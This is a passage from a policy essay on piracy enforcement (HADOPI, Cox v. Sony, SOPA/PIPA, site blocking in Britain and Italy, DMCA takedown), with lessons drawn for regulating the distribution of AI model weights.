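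France tried a milder approach, called graduated response, in which penalties follow only after repeated warnings. A 2009 law created an authority, HADOPI, which acted on reports from copyright owners. It emailed the holder of an internet account after the first infringement and sent a registered letter after the second. After a third within a year, it could refer the case to a court, which could suspend the account for up to a month.

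Danaher and colleagues compared weekly iTunes sales in France with those in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium, using data from the four major record labels. Before March 2009, French sales followed nearly the same trend as the average of the other five countries. After that, song sales rose by about 48 per cent in France and 25.5 per cent elsewhere, which left French sales 22.5 per cent higher than the researchers expected without the law. Album sales showed a similar gain.

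The timing makes it doubtful that the warnings caused the rise. French sales pulled ahead in March 2009, when parliament was debating the law and the press was covering it heavily. The law took effect that October, the first warnings went out in September 2010, and nobody had been punished when the data ended in May 2011. Internet searches for "HADOPI" rose at the same time as sales, and Danaher and colleagues argue that people changed their behaviour when they heard about the law, before anyone was warned or punished under it.

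Something else in France could have increased sales that spring, so the researchers compared genres. Sales rose by about 30 per cent for rap and hip hop, which people pirated most, and by only 7 per cent for a group of little-pirated genres that included classical and jazz. A fall in piracy would produce that pattern, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an equal rise in every genre. The researchers also found that French people had not bought an unusually large number of iPhones and iPods. The record industry's international body paid one of the researchers to present the results and write a non-technical version, though the team says it did the research independently.

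Danaher and colleagues estimated the gain at €13.8 million a year if independent labels benefited as much as the major ones. About 30 per cent of that went to iTunes, leaving about €9.7 million for artists and labels, while the authority reportedly cost €12 million a year to run. This comparison leaves out films, music sold by other shops, and the burden on people who received warnings.

Other research gives less reason to think the effect lasted. According to Techdirt's *Study*, Ruben Savelkoul compared French music sales with those in two other countries and also found an increase, which was strongest for popular artists but later shrank. Danaher and colleagues could not tell statistically whether the effect they found was fading. Aguiar and colleagues cite *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (2014) as evidence that people respond to stricter enforcement by changing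 how they get pirated files. They also cite *Graduated response policies to digital piracy* (2017) and an earlier study, which found that stricter laws had no lasting effect on cinema revenue in six countries, including France.

### What Cox v. Sony requires of internet providers

Internet providers looked like a better target than individual users because they are few, easy to find and able to pay. A provider can also match an internet address to a customer's account, though not to a particular person in the household. Sony and other music companies hired a firm to trace addresses used for infringement. In about two years, the firm sent 163,148 notices to Cox, an American provider with roughly six million subscribers.

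Cox had its own form of graduated response. It sent a warning after the second notice about an account, suspended service after further notices until the customer acknowledged the warning, and ended service after 13 notices. The music companies sued, arguing that Cox kept serving customers it knew were infringing copyright. In 2019 a jury awarded them $1 billion for more than 10,000 works, almost $100,000 per work, as Stohr reports in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* (2026). An appeals court threw out the award and the finding of vicarious liability, but agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement.

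On 25 March 2026 all nine justices of the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe. The National Law Review's *Knowledge Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that a copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways:

- The provider induced the infringement through specific acts, such as marketing its service as a tool for piracy.
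- The provider tailored the service to infringement, so that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Cox had done neither, since it forbade infringement in its contracts and an internet connection has many lawful uses. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but would have left open other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting.

The law professor Tyler Ochoa thinks the majority rejected a test that appeals courts had used for over 50 years, under which knowledge and material help were enough for liability (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). A service like Napster could still lose if it had promoted piracy or had little use besides piracy. It could also lose under vicarious liability, which the Court did not consider. Copyright owners may ask Congress to change the law, but Ochoa doubts that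 Congress will agree on anything.

The decision also gives internet providers less reason to act on the notices they receive. Copyright law protects providers that meet certain conditions, including having a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. But the Court said that losing this protection does not make a provider liable, so a provider that would probably win in court without the protection has less need for it.

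### Television on iTunes and Hulu

Copyright owners can also reduce piracy by making the legal product easier to get. Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2015) describe a test of this in *Understanding Media Markets in the Digital Age*. NBC, an American television network, supplied about 40 per cent of the video on Apple's iTunes store until 30 November 2007, when it withdrew all its programmes after a dispute over prices. ABC, CBS and Fox kept theirs in the store, so their programmes served as the control group.

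Piracy of NBC's programmes rose by 11 per cent compared with the others, but its DVD sales did not change, so NBC lost its iTunes sales without selling more DVDs, at least in the short run. Television companies had worried that cheap downloads would reduce sales of their more profitable DVDs, but this result suggests that many iTunes customers would not have bought the DVDs anyway.

A second test measured the effect of adding a legal source. On 6 July 2009 ABC put recent episodes of nine series on Hulu, a free, advertising-funded streaming site. The researchers tracked pirated downloads of these episodes for four weeks before and after, along with episodes of 62 series whose availability on Hulu had not changed. Average downloads fell by 41 per cent for the nine series and by 23 per cent for the others, since interest in old episodes fades. After a fuller statistical comparison, the researchers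 concluded that adding the nine series to Hulu had reduced piracy of them by 15 to 20 per cent.

Hulu had this effect even though viewers had to watch advertisements and could see only the five latest episodes of a series. Most of the piracy continued, although the legal version was also free. The study covered only a few weeks in summer and one BitTorrent site, and it did not measure whether Hulu took viewers from ordinary television.

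Danaher and colleagues wanted to know how HADOPI had affected Spotify and its French competitor Deezer, but subscription music services had developed so unevenly across Europe that no group of countries made a fair comparison with France.

Neither lawsuits nor legal alternatives ended piracy. Aguiar and colleagues noted in 2018 that piracy rates were still high after more than a decade of enforcement, and that video piracy had increased. They thought wider choice and lower prices might persuade more people to pay.

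### What a legal alternative to downloading weights can do

For AI models, the closest equivalent to iTunes or Hulu is hosted access, in which people use a closed model through its developer's monitored service. This suits most people who want a chatbot or help with programming, because they don't need expensive hardware, but some lawful uses still require the weights themselves.

Hosted access to a model has nothing to offer someone who wants a prohibited use. A convenient legal service such as Hulu may win over someone who pirates a television episode, because it offers the same episode. A monitored AI service tries to refuse to help anyone make a weapon, and the monitoring gives people who want that help another reason to prefer a private copy of the weights. A television network benefits from each viewer it wins back, but a hosted service could attract nearly everyone who would otherwise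 download a model and still not attract the most dangerous users.

Good hosted access could still make a restriction on weights easier to justify, since fewer lawful users would lose something they need. It may also attract some people who would otherwise run a model privately, which would let the provider monitor their use. NBC's withdrawal from iTunes suggests that if a government or company closed a hosted service while similar weights remained available to download, some customers would probably switch to those weights.

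## The defeat of SOPA and PIPA in 2012

American judges could close Napster because they had power over the company. By 2010 many pirate sites were registered and run abroad, where their owners could largely ignore American judgments. Congress therefore considered two bills aimed at the American companies that these sites relied on for visitors and income. Senator Patrick Leahy introduced the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in May 2011, and Representative Lamar Smith introduced the broader Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) that October. Congressional leaders shelved both in January 2012, two days after Wikipedia and other sites shut down for a day in protest.

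### What the bills would have required

Both bills let the Attorney General ask a federal court for an order against a foreign pirate site, even if nobody could find its owner. The Attorney General could then serve that order on four kinds of American company. The original text of SOPA, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Online Piracy Act* (2011), normally gave them five days to act:

- Internet providers would have to stop their American subscribers from reaching the site, including by preventing its domain name from leading to it.
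- Search engines would have to stop linking directly to it.
- Payment firms would have to stop processing payments to it from American customers.
- Advertising firms would have to stop placing advertisements on the site or for it, and stop paying it or taking its money.

The Attorney General could also sue anyone who knowingly supplied a tool designed to get around these measures. A company had a defence if it could not comply without an unreasonable economic burden.

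Copyright and trademark owners could start their own actions, but neither bill let them demand that an internet provider block a site or that a search engine remove it. Under PIPA they needed a court order, which they could use only against payment and advertising firms. The first version of SOPA let an owner begin without a judge by sending a notice to a payment or advertising firm, which then had five days to cut off the site unless the site filed an objection. A foreign site that objected had to accept the authority of American courts. If the site objected or the firm ignored the notice, the owner could sue the site.

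SOPA's notices applied to any site "dedicated to theft of U.S. property", whether foreign or American. The bill defined that phrase more broadly than it sounds. It included sites designed or marketed to offer services in a way that "engages in, enables, or facilitates" infringement, and sites whose operators deliberately avoided confirming that users were probably infringing copyright.

Smith released a much narrower version on 12 December 2011. The Congressional Research Service's *Online Copyright Infringement and Counterfeiting* lists the changes. Smith limited the bill to foreign sites and removed the notices, the words "enables, or facilitates", and the clause about operators who avoided knowing. Without the notices, owners would have to go to court first. Providers would still have to block sites, but they could choose the least burdensome method and would not have to do anything that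 harmed the security of the domain-name system. The House Judiciary Committee debated amendments to this version on 15 and 16 December without finishing.

### The case for reaching foreign sites through American companies

Supporters argued that existing law did not reach foreign sites. The federal agency Immigration and Customs Enforcement had seized 350 domain names in about 17 months, but it could seize only names registered in the United States. Copyright owners could ask an American host to remove a pirated film, but the operators of foreign pirate sites had little reason to respond to such requests. The bills' supporters included film and music companies, labour unions and manufacturers worried about counterfeit goods.

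They could not say precisely how much harm foreign sites caused. A report commissioned by NBC Universal claimed that nearly 24 per cent of the world's internet traffic was infringing, but that figure measures copying rather than lost sales. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, had warned in 2010 that the economic effects of piracy were hard to quantify.

Cutting off a site's income also had a discouraging precedent. In 2006 Congress told American payment companies to stop handling money for illegal online gambling, but according to the Congressional Research Service, some members later complained that millions of Americans were still gambling online. Pirate sites might have been more vulnerable than gambling sites, since many relied on advertising and a visitor who wants a free film has no reason to help the site get paid.

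### The engineers' warning about domain-name filtering

The most influential technical objection came from five engineers and researchers who had helped design, run or study the domain-name system (DNS), the directory that matches website names to numerical addresses. When someone types a website's name, their computer looks up the address through a DNS server, usually one run by their internet provider. PIPA would have required the provider to withhold a blocked site's address and send the user to a government notice instead.

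In *Security and Other Technical Concerns Raised by the DNS Filtering Requirements* (2011), Crocker, Dagon and colleagues predicted that people would easily evade such a filter, because the site would stay online at the same address. A user could switch to another DNS server by changing one setting, and tens of millions of open servers were available, many outside the United States. A pirate site could also change the setting for its visitors automatically, as some malicious websites already did.

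The engineers also warned of two security problems. One involved DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures that lets a computer check that an address came from the owner of the domain name, which helps stop criminals from sending people to false sites. Software using DNSSEC would treat a redirection to a government notice as a forgery. If the server gave no answer instead, the software could not distinguish a court order from an attack.

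The other harm would come from people evading the filters. Those who switched from their internet provider's DNS server to reach a pirate site would use the new server for everything else, including banking, and its operator might be careless or dishonest. Providers would also lose data they use to detect attacks.

Supporters replied that providers already filtered spam and malicious software without harming the internet, and that engineers could adapt DNSSEC. The first reply did not address evasion, since few people try to get around a filter that protects them from a virus. The second was more reasonable because few applications used DNSSEC yet, as Crocker and colleagues conceded.

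How much damage filtering would have done depended mainly on how many people would switch DNS servers to avoid it. If few did, filtering would also have blocked more piracy. The engineers' best evidence came from domain seizures. After the government seized rojadirecta.com, for example, traffic to its replacement, rojadirecta.es, soon reached a similar level. This shows that a site can easily move to a new name and keep its users, but not that millions of people would change their DNS settings. Researchers have since studied blocking in countries that adopted it.

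The engineers were hard to dismiss as defenders of piracy because they did not object to enforcing copyright and supported PIPA's other remedies. One of them wrote on CircleID (2011), a website about internet infrastructure, that all five owned copyrights and did not believe that "content wants to be free".

### The objections about lawful sites and free speech

Internet companies worried most about SOPA's definitions. Since 1998, American law had protected a host from damages for its users' copyright infringement if it removed material after a complaint, and the host did not have to search for infringement itself. Critics thought SOPA would undo this arrangement, because a video site such as YouTube or a storage service such as Dropbox might have to monitor its users to avoid being accused of deliberately ignoring infringement. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned in *The Stop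 Online Piracy Act* that the bill would create major new litigation risks for services that existing law protected.

The notices made this worse because a false one under SOPA could cut off a whole site's income, whereas a copyright owner's false complaint to a host under the 1998 law may lead the host to remove one video. Supporters answered that payment and advertising firms would be reluctant to drop paying customers, and the bill made people who knowingly lied in a notice liable for damages.

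Opponents also called the bills censorship, because an order against an entire site could block lawful speech along with pirated films. Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, compared domain blocking to China's controls on speech, and others feared that repressive governments would cite the American example. Supporters pointed out that courts had long issued orders against copyright infringement and that a site would normally have a chance to defend itself. They accepted that blocking a whole site over a few infringing items would raise serious free-speech problems, but said neither bill allowed it. Smith's December version limited an order to the infringing part of a site where the court had identified one.

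### The protest of January 2012

PIPA was closer to passing. The Senate Judiciary Committee had approved it in May 2011, but Senator Ron Wyden announced that he would object to bringing it to the floor, and three other senators joined him. The majority leader, Harry Reid, needed a procedural vote to overcome their objections and scheduled it for 24 January 2012.

On 14 January the White House answered an online petition asking President Obama to veto SOPA. Three officials, including the cybersecurity coordinator, wrote that the administration wanted new legal tools against foreign piracy but would not support a bill that "reduces freedom of expression, increases cybersecurity risk" or undermines innovation on the internet.

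Four days later Wikipedia, Reddit, Mozilla and other sites shut down their pages for 24 hours. Boing Boing's *Report shows how the anti-SOPA fight came from the bottom up* (2013), a sympathetic blog post, credits the wider campaign with millions of phone calls to Congress. Several members of Congress withdrew their support for the bills as written.

On 20 January Reid postponed the vote "in light of recent events". Moments later Smith put off further work on SOPA until there was wider agreement. Both men still hoped for a compromise, but a year later Congress's official record of the bill, *Bill Summary & Status*, listed the unfinished committee session of 16 December 2011 as the latest major action.

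### Why the bills failed

The Congressional Research Service gives two explanations for the postponement. Its report's summary says the postponement followed intense lobbying, while the body attributes it to the online protests, public opinion and unfavourable press coverage.

Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013), in *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*, studied how the opposition developed. They mapped the spread of the debate using 9,757 online stories about the bills and an earlier version of PIPA, published from September 2010 to January 2012. Their main finding, quoted in E Pluribus Unum's *Berkman Center maps networked public sphere’s role in SOPA/PIPA debate* (2013), is that small technology news sites, campaign groups and individuals scrutinised the bills first. Traditional media then brought their scrutiny to a larger audience.

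This is good evidence against the claim, common in Washington afterwards, that Google or Wikipedia had simply led the public. But published stories cannot show what a company's lobbyists told a senator in private or why the senator changed position. Public protest and corporate power are also hard to separate in this case, because the campaign groups supplied the argument and popular websites showed it to people who had never heard of the bills.

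The technical defects cannot explain the timing of the bills' defeat. Crocker circulated the engineers' paper on 25 May 2011, according to an email that Vande Walle forwarded to an internet policy mailing list (*PROTECT IP white paper*, 2011). The Senate committee approved PIPA the next day. Five months later, Smith put the same kind of filtering into SOPA. He removed the explicit requirement in December, but the protest still went ahead.

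The defects still mattered, because they gave people who wanted stronger copyright enforcement respectable reasons to oppose the bills. The White House statement listed cybersecurity alongside free expression. Probably the engineers and campaign groups made the bills open to attack, Wyden's objection gave their case time to spread, and the blackout made supporting the bills politically risky.

### Voluntary agreements and the return of site blocking

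The financial remedies survived as voluntary agreements. Visa, MasterCard, PayPal and other payment firms had already agreed in 2011 to stop serving sites that sold pirated or counterfeit goods. In July 2013 several advertising networks, including those of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, adopted guidelines for handling complaints about pirate sites. Such agreements avoid a fight in Congress, but they bind only the companies that join, and a site that loses its income under one must sue to have a judge review the decision.

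Opposition to copyright enforcement spread to Europe. After street protests in many cities, the European Parliament voted in July 2012 to reject the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), which the European Union had signed in January. Website blocking had been the most disputed remedy in Washington, but the final treaty did not require it, so the European protesters' objections went beyond that.

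Site blocking stayed off the agenda in the United States until January 2025, when Representative Zoe Lofgren proposed a new bill, according to Van der Sar's *Rep. Issa Files Competing U.S. Pirate Site Blocking Bill*. By September 2026, two bills were competing. Darrell Issa, who had sponsored a milder alternative to SOPA in the House in 2012, introduced one. Lofgren and Senator Thom Tillis led the other, the DEFEND IP Act. Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026) lists Marsha Blackburn and Adam Schiff among the bill's Senate leaders. Both had been original sponsors of SOPA when they were in the House.

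The DEFEND IP Act avoids several of SOPA's mistakes. According to Van der Sar's *Unified U.S. Site Blocking Bill Targets ISPs and DNS Resolvers*, a court must first find that a foreign site is primarily designed for piracy, has no other commercially significant purpose, or is deliberately marketed for piracy. The copyright owner then asks for a blocking order, and the judge must consider whether blocking is feasible and effective and whether a less burdensome measure would work. The order lasts a year and cannot dictate which technique providers use. It can apply only to broadband providers with at least 50,000 subscribers and to public DNS services with annual revenue above $100 million.

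The new bill goes further than its predecessors in letting copyright owners seek blocking orders themselves. Public Knowledge, a campaign group, warns that an order to a global DNS service would block the site worldwide. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also opposes the bill, as Trendacosta (2026) explains in *Site-Blocking Will Not Defend IP, No Matter the Bill’s Name*. Film and music companies support it. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027.

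### Lessons for rules on distributing weights

SOPA's phrase "enables, or facilitates" would be at least as troublesome in a rule on model weights. A ban on hosting models that facilitate hacking could cover almost any model that writes good software. A government could instead list particular models, or define a dangerous ability and a test for it, but a list is easy to evade because someone can fine-tune a listed model slightly and post it as a new one. Smith narrowed SOPA's definitions five weeks before the blackout, but the campaign against the bill was already well under way, and it still failed. A government would therefore do better to start with a narrow draft than to narrow a broad one later.

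A rule on distributing model weights would also affect hosts such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which mostly carry lawful files. An order to remove a named file would be easy for a host to follow and would leave its other files in place. A duty to find and remove every dangerous model would be closer to what YouTube and Dropbox feared from SOPA, and a cautious host might delete harmless models too. Blocking a foreign host by domain name would be even cruder, since it would block access to every model stored there.

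The remedy that drew the least opposition in 2012 was to stop payment and advertising firms from doing business with pirate sites. This would probably do little to control AI model weights, because people usually download open weights for free, and an uploader who wants no income would lose nothing.

Early technical review is sensible, but the review of SOPA was early, public and expert and still had no effect for months. Review has to come at a stage where lawmakers cannot ignore it. New York's printer law, for example, delays the rules if a working group finds that blocking technology is not feasible. A law on weights could likewise require evidence that hosts can recognise altered copies of a banned model before it obliges hosts to remove them. But opponents could use a feasibility test to delay the rule indefinitely.

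SOPA was also opposed by organised lawful users, who ran websites that millions of people visited every day. The researchers and companies that need open weights can organise too, but they are less able to inconvenience the public. Most people use AI through hosted services, which could keep running under a ban on distributing weights. A restriction might therefore pass more easily than SOPA even if it did more harm to the people who depend on the files. A government that wants to avoid that harm would have to consult those users, since it may not hear from them otherwise.

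### Where the comparison fails

SOPA was mainly meant to protect copyright owners' income, although its supporters also mentioned counterfeit medicines. The case for restricting model weights rests on public safety, including the fear that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Voters may accept more inconvenience to prevent deaths than to protect film revenue, and a single failure of control could do far more harm. That makes both good and weak rules easier to pass, because politicians may not want to be seen opposing a safety measure.

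The public was also paying attention to AI before Congress had settled on a bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll at that month's elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined AI with data centres, and a voter angry about a local data centre may have no opinion on model weights. Still, a campaign against a weights bill would have to persuade people who already had views about AI, whereas most Americans first heard of SOPA from its opponents.

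Companies would also split differently over a bill to restrict open model weights. In 2012 the largest internet companies were mostly on one side and the film and music industries on the other. AI developers are divided among themselves, and sometimes internally. OpenAI, for example, sells closed models and has also published open weights. A company that sells access to a closed model could gain from a rule that removes free competitors, so some AI companies might lobby for the bill.

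The developer of a powerful model is usually a known company, so a government can regulate the first release of its weights directly, without imposing duties on hosts or internet providers. Congress did not have that option with pirate sites. Such a rule works only for developers within the government's jurisdiction. If an American rule stopped releases at home while a foreign company kept publishing its weights, Congress would face the same problem that led to SOPA, and someone would probably propose blocking the foreign site.

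## Blocking pirate sites where it was tried

While Congress was still debating SOPA, British courts had begun ordering internet providers to block pirate sites. The first order, in October 2011, covered Newzbin2, an index of pirated files. By April 2015 British courts had ordered blocks on more than 125 sites, according to *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020). More than 25 countries had tried blocking by then or soon after.

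A block makes a site harder to reach for customers of certain internet providers, but the site stays online. The block's value depends on how many of those customers give up rather than find another way to reach it.

### How a block works and how people get round it

The simplest method, proposed in PIPA, is DNS filtering, in which the provider withholds the blocked site's numerical address. Customers can avoid this by switching to another DNS server, so some authorities now want the companies that run those servers to block sites too. CNews' *США готовят закон о блокировке зарубежных «пиратских» сайтов* (2026) reports that Google began doing so for Italy's communications regulator in 2025. In April 2026 a Paris appeal court confirmed that French law allows orders requiring this.

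A provider can also discard all traffic to the site's numerical address. Users cannot get around this block by changing DNS servers, but hosting companies often put many customers' websites behind one address, and the block cuts off all of them. An order can combine the two methods, which makes the block harder to evade but still risks cutting off lawful sites.

In Britain a copyright owner has to persuade a judge to order a block. Italy's regulator can issue orders itself, which is faster, but no judge checks them first.

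The operators of a blocked site can put up a mirror, a copy under a new name, and the order does not cover it until someone adds that name. Other people may run a proxy, a site that fetches the blocked pages and passes them on. A user can subscribe to a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through a server elsewhere, often in another country, so that the user's internet provider cannot tell which site they are visiting. The easiest response is often to visit a different pirate site.

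### Three rounds of blocking in Britain

Danaher and colleagues studied three rounds of blocking by the same six providers, which had 98 per cent of the British market. In 2012 the providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular pirate site, with a reported 3.7 million users. They blocked 19 video sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014.

The data came from a company that pays people to let software record which websites they visit on their computers. The researchers had individual records for 24,620 people in 2014. For the earlier rounds, the company sorted people into ten groups by how often they used the blocked sites and released only each group's averages.

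Since the blocks applied to nearly everyone in the country, the researchers compared heavier users of the blocked sites with lighter ones, much as Danaher and Smith had compared countries by their use of Megaupload. Someone who had visited those sites fifty times a month lost much more than someone who had never visited them, but both could see the same new programmes on Netflix. If visits to paid streaming sites grew more among the heavier users, the researchers attributed the extra growth to the block. This assumes that visits in both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. They checked that assumption against the three months before each block.

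| Block | Change in visits to paid streaming sites | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | No lasting increase | More visits to other BitTorrent sites and to VPN sites |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Up 8% among users of the blocked sites | Fewer visits to cyberlockers, more to VPN sites |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Up 7% to 12% among users of the blocked sites | Fewer visits to other pirate sites, no clear change for VPN sites |

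Visits to the blocked sites themselves fell by 80 to 95 per cent in every round. Most Britons apparently did not use a VPN to return to the same site, although the engineers who opposed SOPA had warned that people could easily evade such blocks. The tracking software ran on the Britons' own computers, so it would have recorded any visits made through a VPN.

Many users did go to other sites. The heaviest users of The Pirate Bay visited it about 231 times a month on average before the block and 12 times after. Their visits to other BitTorrent sites rose from 80 to 103 a month, which replaced only about a tenth of the lost visits. But a person can download several films in one visit, so we can't tell from these figures how much piracy fell.

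The gain in legal viewing after the 2014 block was small in absolute terms. Users of the blocked sites averaged fewer than three visits a month to paid streaming services, so a 7 to 12 per cent increase meant roughly one extra visit every four to six months. Danaher and colleagues also estimated that the block brought these services 44,000 to 60,000 new subscribers in Great Britain, equal to 2 or 3 per cent of Netflix's British growth over the following year. The gain may still be worthwhile for the studios, but the researchers did not know what the blocks cost.

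The 2014 result may also depend heavily on a few very active pirates. The 122 people who had visited the blocked sites more than 50 times a month increased their visits to paid services from 1.0 to 3.2 a month. The 1,650 people who had made 5 to 50 visits increased theirs by less than those who had hardly used the blocked sites. These are simple averages, and the researchers' statistical model gives a fairer comparison because it accounts for lasting differences between individuals.

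An earlier analysis of the 2014 block, the Technology Policy Institute's *Website Blocking Revisited*, found that visits to paid services rose 6 per cent and that the number of videos watched on free services with advertising rose 10 per cent. The figure for paid services reached only a 75 per cent confidence level, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Interest in VPNs, Research Shows* (2020), well short of the 95 per cent that researchers usually require. The published estimate is statistically stronger, but the difference suggests that the result is sensitive to the method. The earlier analysis also found that total piracy fell 22 per cent among users of the blocked sites. The published paper does not estimate how far visits to other pirate sites fell, because heavier users had already started to visit them less before the block.

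### Why blocking many sites did more

Danaher and colleagues think the main reason is the effort of finding a replacement. Someone who lost access to The Pirate Bay in 2012 probably already knew another site. When providers blocked dozens of popular sites, fewer people knew one that still worked. An unfamiliar pirate site may be hard to use or infect the visitor's computer, so paying for Netflix becomes more attractive.

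Blocking so many sites might instead have frightened people by making enforcement look more serious. Fear should have reduced every kind of piracy, but when the researchers tested this with the 2013 data, they found that visits fell at cyberlockers and not at BitTorrent sites. Some of the blocked sites had linked to films on cyberlockers, so blocking them made those films harder to find without affecting BitTorrent sites. This favours the first explanation, though not conclusively, since heavier users were already turning to other BitTorrent sites before the 2013 block.

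The paper cites a randomised experiment that gives further support. In 2019 Sivan, Smith and Telang found that people were more likely to watch a film legally when a search engine ranked the pirate links lower. Inconvenience alone could therefore change what people did, without any blocking or threats.

The 2013 blocks covered more sites than the 2012 block, but they also came when more people used paid streaming. Netflix had launched in Britain only in January 2012. Blocking The Pirate Bay alone might have had more effect in 2013, when its users had a better-known legal alternative.

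The study also does not show whether the gains lasted, because the data end three months after each block. Former users of the blocked sites may have later found new ones they trusted.

### Who paid for the research, and what others found

The team did this work at a Carnegie Mellon University research centre that receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, which represents the film studios. The researchers say they worked independently and that the association had no control over the paper. In TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, Danaher says that when he gets studio data through the centre, he is guaranteed the right to publish whatever he finds. The team did report that blocking The Pirate Bay had failed to increase legal viewing, a result the studios would not have wanted.

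Other researchers have reached the same conclusion about blocking a single site. A 2014 study by Poort and colleagues found that a Dutch block of The Pirate Bay produced no lasting fall in piracy. The German experience with kino.to, whose users soon moved to other sites, also supports this conclusion. The British evidence that blocking many sites works has less independent support. It comes from one team and one company's data, and three members of that team also wrote a 2024 follow-up.

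### Italy's thirty-minute blocks

A court order can take weeks, which is too slow to block an illegal stream of a live football match. In February 2024 Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, launched Piracy Shield, an automated system designed mainly for live sport. Approved copyright owners enter the domain names and IP addresses of illegal streams, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes.

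That leaves little time to find out who else uses an address. In its first month the system blocked an address belonging to Cloudflare, an American company that carries traffic for millions of websites, and Italians lost access to lawful sites that shared it. In October 2024 it blocked a domain that Google Drive uses for downloads, so for several hours many people in Italy couldn't download their own files.

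AGCOM also wanted Cloudflare to block pirate sites through its public DNS service. Unlike Google, which chose to comply, Cloudflare refused, objecting to the lack of judicial oversight and to the effect on a service that people use worldwide. AGCOM fined it about €14 million in January 2026, and Cloudflare's chief executive said the company would fight the fine and might withdraw services from Italy.

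### American bills since 2025

The American proposals would be much slower for ordinary pirate sites. Lofgren's January 2025 bill, the *Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act* (2025), or FADPA, requires a court finding against the site and then a blocking order, as does the later DEFEND IP Act. Under FADPA, the site's operator has 30 days to object to the finding, and providers normally have 15 days to carry out the order. A Senate discussion draft, the *Block BEARD Act of 2025* (2025), uses a similar process but gives the operator 21 days to object.

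Both texts let a provider lift a block temporarily to correct a mistake and let the owner of a wrongly blocked site ask the court to change the order. FADPA protects lawful sites more, because it bars a judge from issuing an order that would interfere with lawful material on another site, while Block BEARD only requires the judge to consider that risk. FADPA also requires courts to publish their orders, which would help outsiders find errors. Block BEARD protects providers from lawsuits over blocks they carry out in good faith, so they would have less reason to resist a doubtful order.

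The DEFEND IP Act, which merged these two texts, gives operators 20 days to respond, but Van der Sar reports that the court can rule without waiting for them. Copyright owners can have an order updated when a site moves to a new name or address. For live events, they can seek an order before the broadcast begins.

The merged bill exempts companies that only provide VPNs. Issa's competing bill covers VPNs with at least 100,000 American users, according to Van der Sar's *U.S. Site Blocking Bill Adds VPNs to the List of Blocking Intermediaries*. Issa's bill does not explain what a VPN with servers in dozens of countries would have to do. The company could block a site only on its American servers, but an American customer could then reach the site through a server in Amsterdam. It could instead block the site for everyone with an American internet address. Courts in France and Spain have already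 ordered VPNs to block pirate sites.

Issa's bill offers up to $250,000 in compensation to a site blocked by mistake, while the DEFEND IP Act offers none. If copyright owners had to pay the compensation themselves, they would have a reason to check their lists. Issa is retiring and Tillis is not seeking re-election, so if the bills lapse, other members will have to revive them.

### What a block could do about model weights

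A government could order internet providers to block foreign sites that offer a dangerous AI model's weights. The British results suggest that this would turn away some casual users, especially if the order covered all the well-known sources at once. If only one host were blocked, people would probably switch to another they knew.

The effect would be weaker on anyone determined to get the file. A film pirate runs into the block each time they want something new to watch, and may decide that a streaming subscription is less trouble. Someone who wants a model has to get past the block only once, perhaps through a mirror or a month of VPN service, and can then keep the weights indefinitely. People who can run a large model on their own hardware are also more likely than the average television viewer to know how to get around a block.

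Faster blocking would help less with model weights than with live sport, because weights stay useful long after a football stream has lost its value, and someone may finish downloading them before the order arrives. A 30-minute deadline might mean fewer early copies, but a rushed order could also block lawful models at the same address, much as Piracy Shield blocked Google Drive.

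## Notice and takedown, and matching known files

A block leaves a pirated film online, and anyone who gets around the block can still download it. If the company hosting the film deletes it, that copy is gone for everyone. American copyright owners request deletion through notice and takedown, a procedure Congress created in 1998 in section 512 of the Copyright Act.

### The procedure under section 512

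As the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains, the law shields hosts, search engines and certain other services from paying damages for their users' copyright infringement. In exchange, they must promptly remove infringing material and meet some other conditions. For a host, the procedure has four steps:

1. The copyright owner or an agent sends a notice that identifies the work and gives the location of the copy. The sender states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and swears, under penalty of perjury, to be acting for the owner.
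2. The host removes the material "expeditiously" and tells the user who posted it. The law sets no deadline, but Terms.Law's *DMCA Takedown Counter Notice Demand Letters* (2025) gives 24 to 72 hours as typical.
3. The user can send a counter-notice, swearing that the removal was a mistake and accepting the authority of a federal court. The host passes it on to the complainant.
4. The host restores the material 10 to 14 business days later, unless the complainant has sued the user by then.

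A host must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". The law does not define those words, so companies set their own thresholds. Cox, for example, ended a customer's service after 13 notices. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, complains that courts have interpreted this duty loosely.

No judge examines a complaint unless somebody sues, and the host has little reason to examine it either, because it may owe damages if it keeps an infringing file but annoys just one user if it removes a lawful one. Karaganis and Urban (2015), in *The rise of the robo notice*, point out that hosts may review complaints and reject bad ones, depending on how much risk they will accept. But review takes staff time, and a user whose file was removed may not want to risk a lawsuit to get it back.

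*Cox v. Sony* gave internet providers less reason to act on notices, and it may have weakened the incentive for hosts as well.

### Five billion links a year

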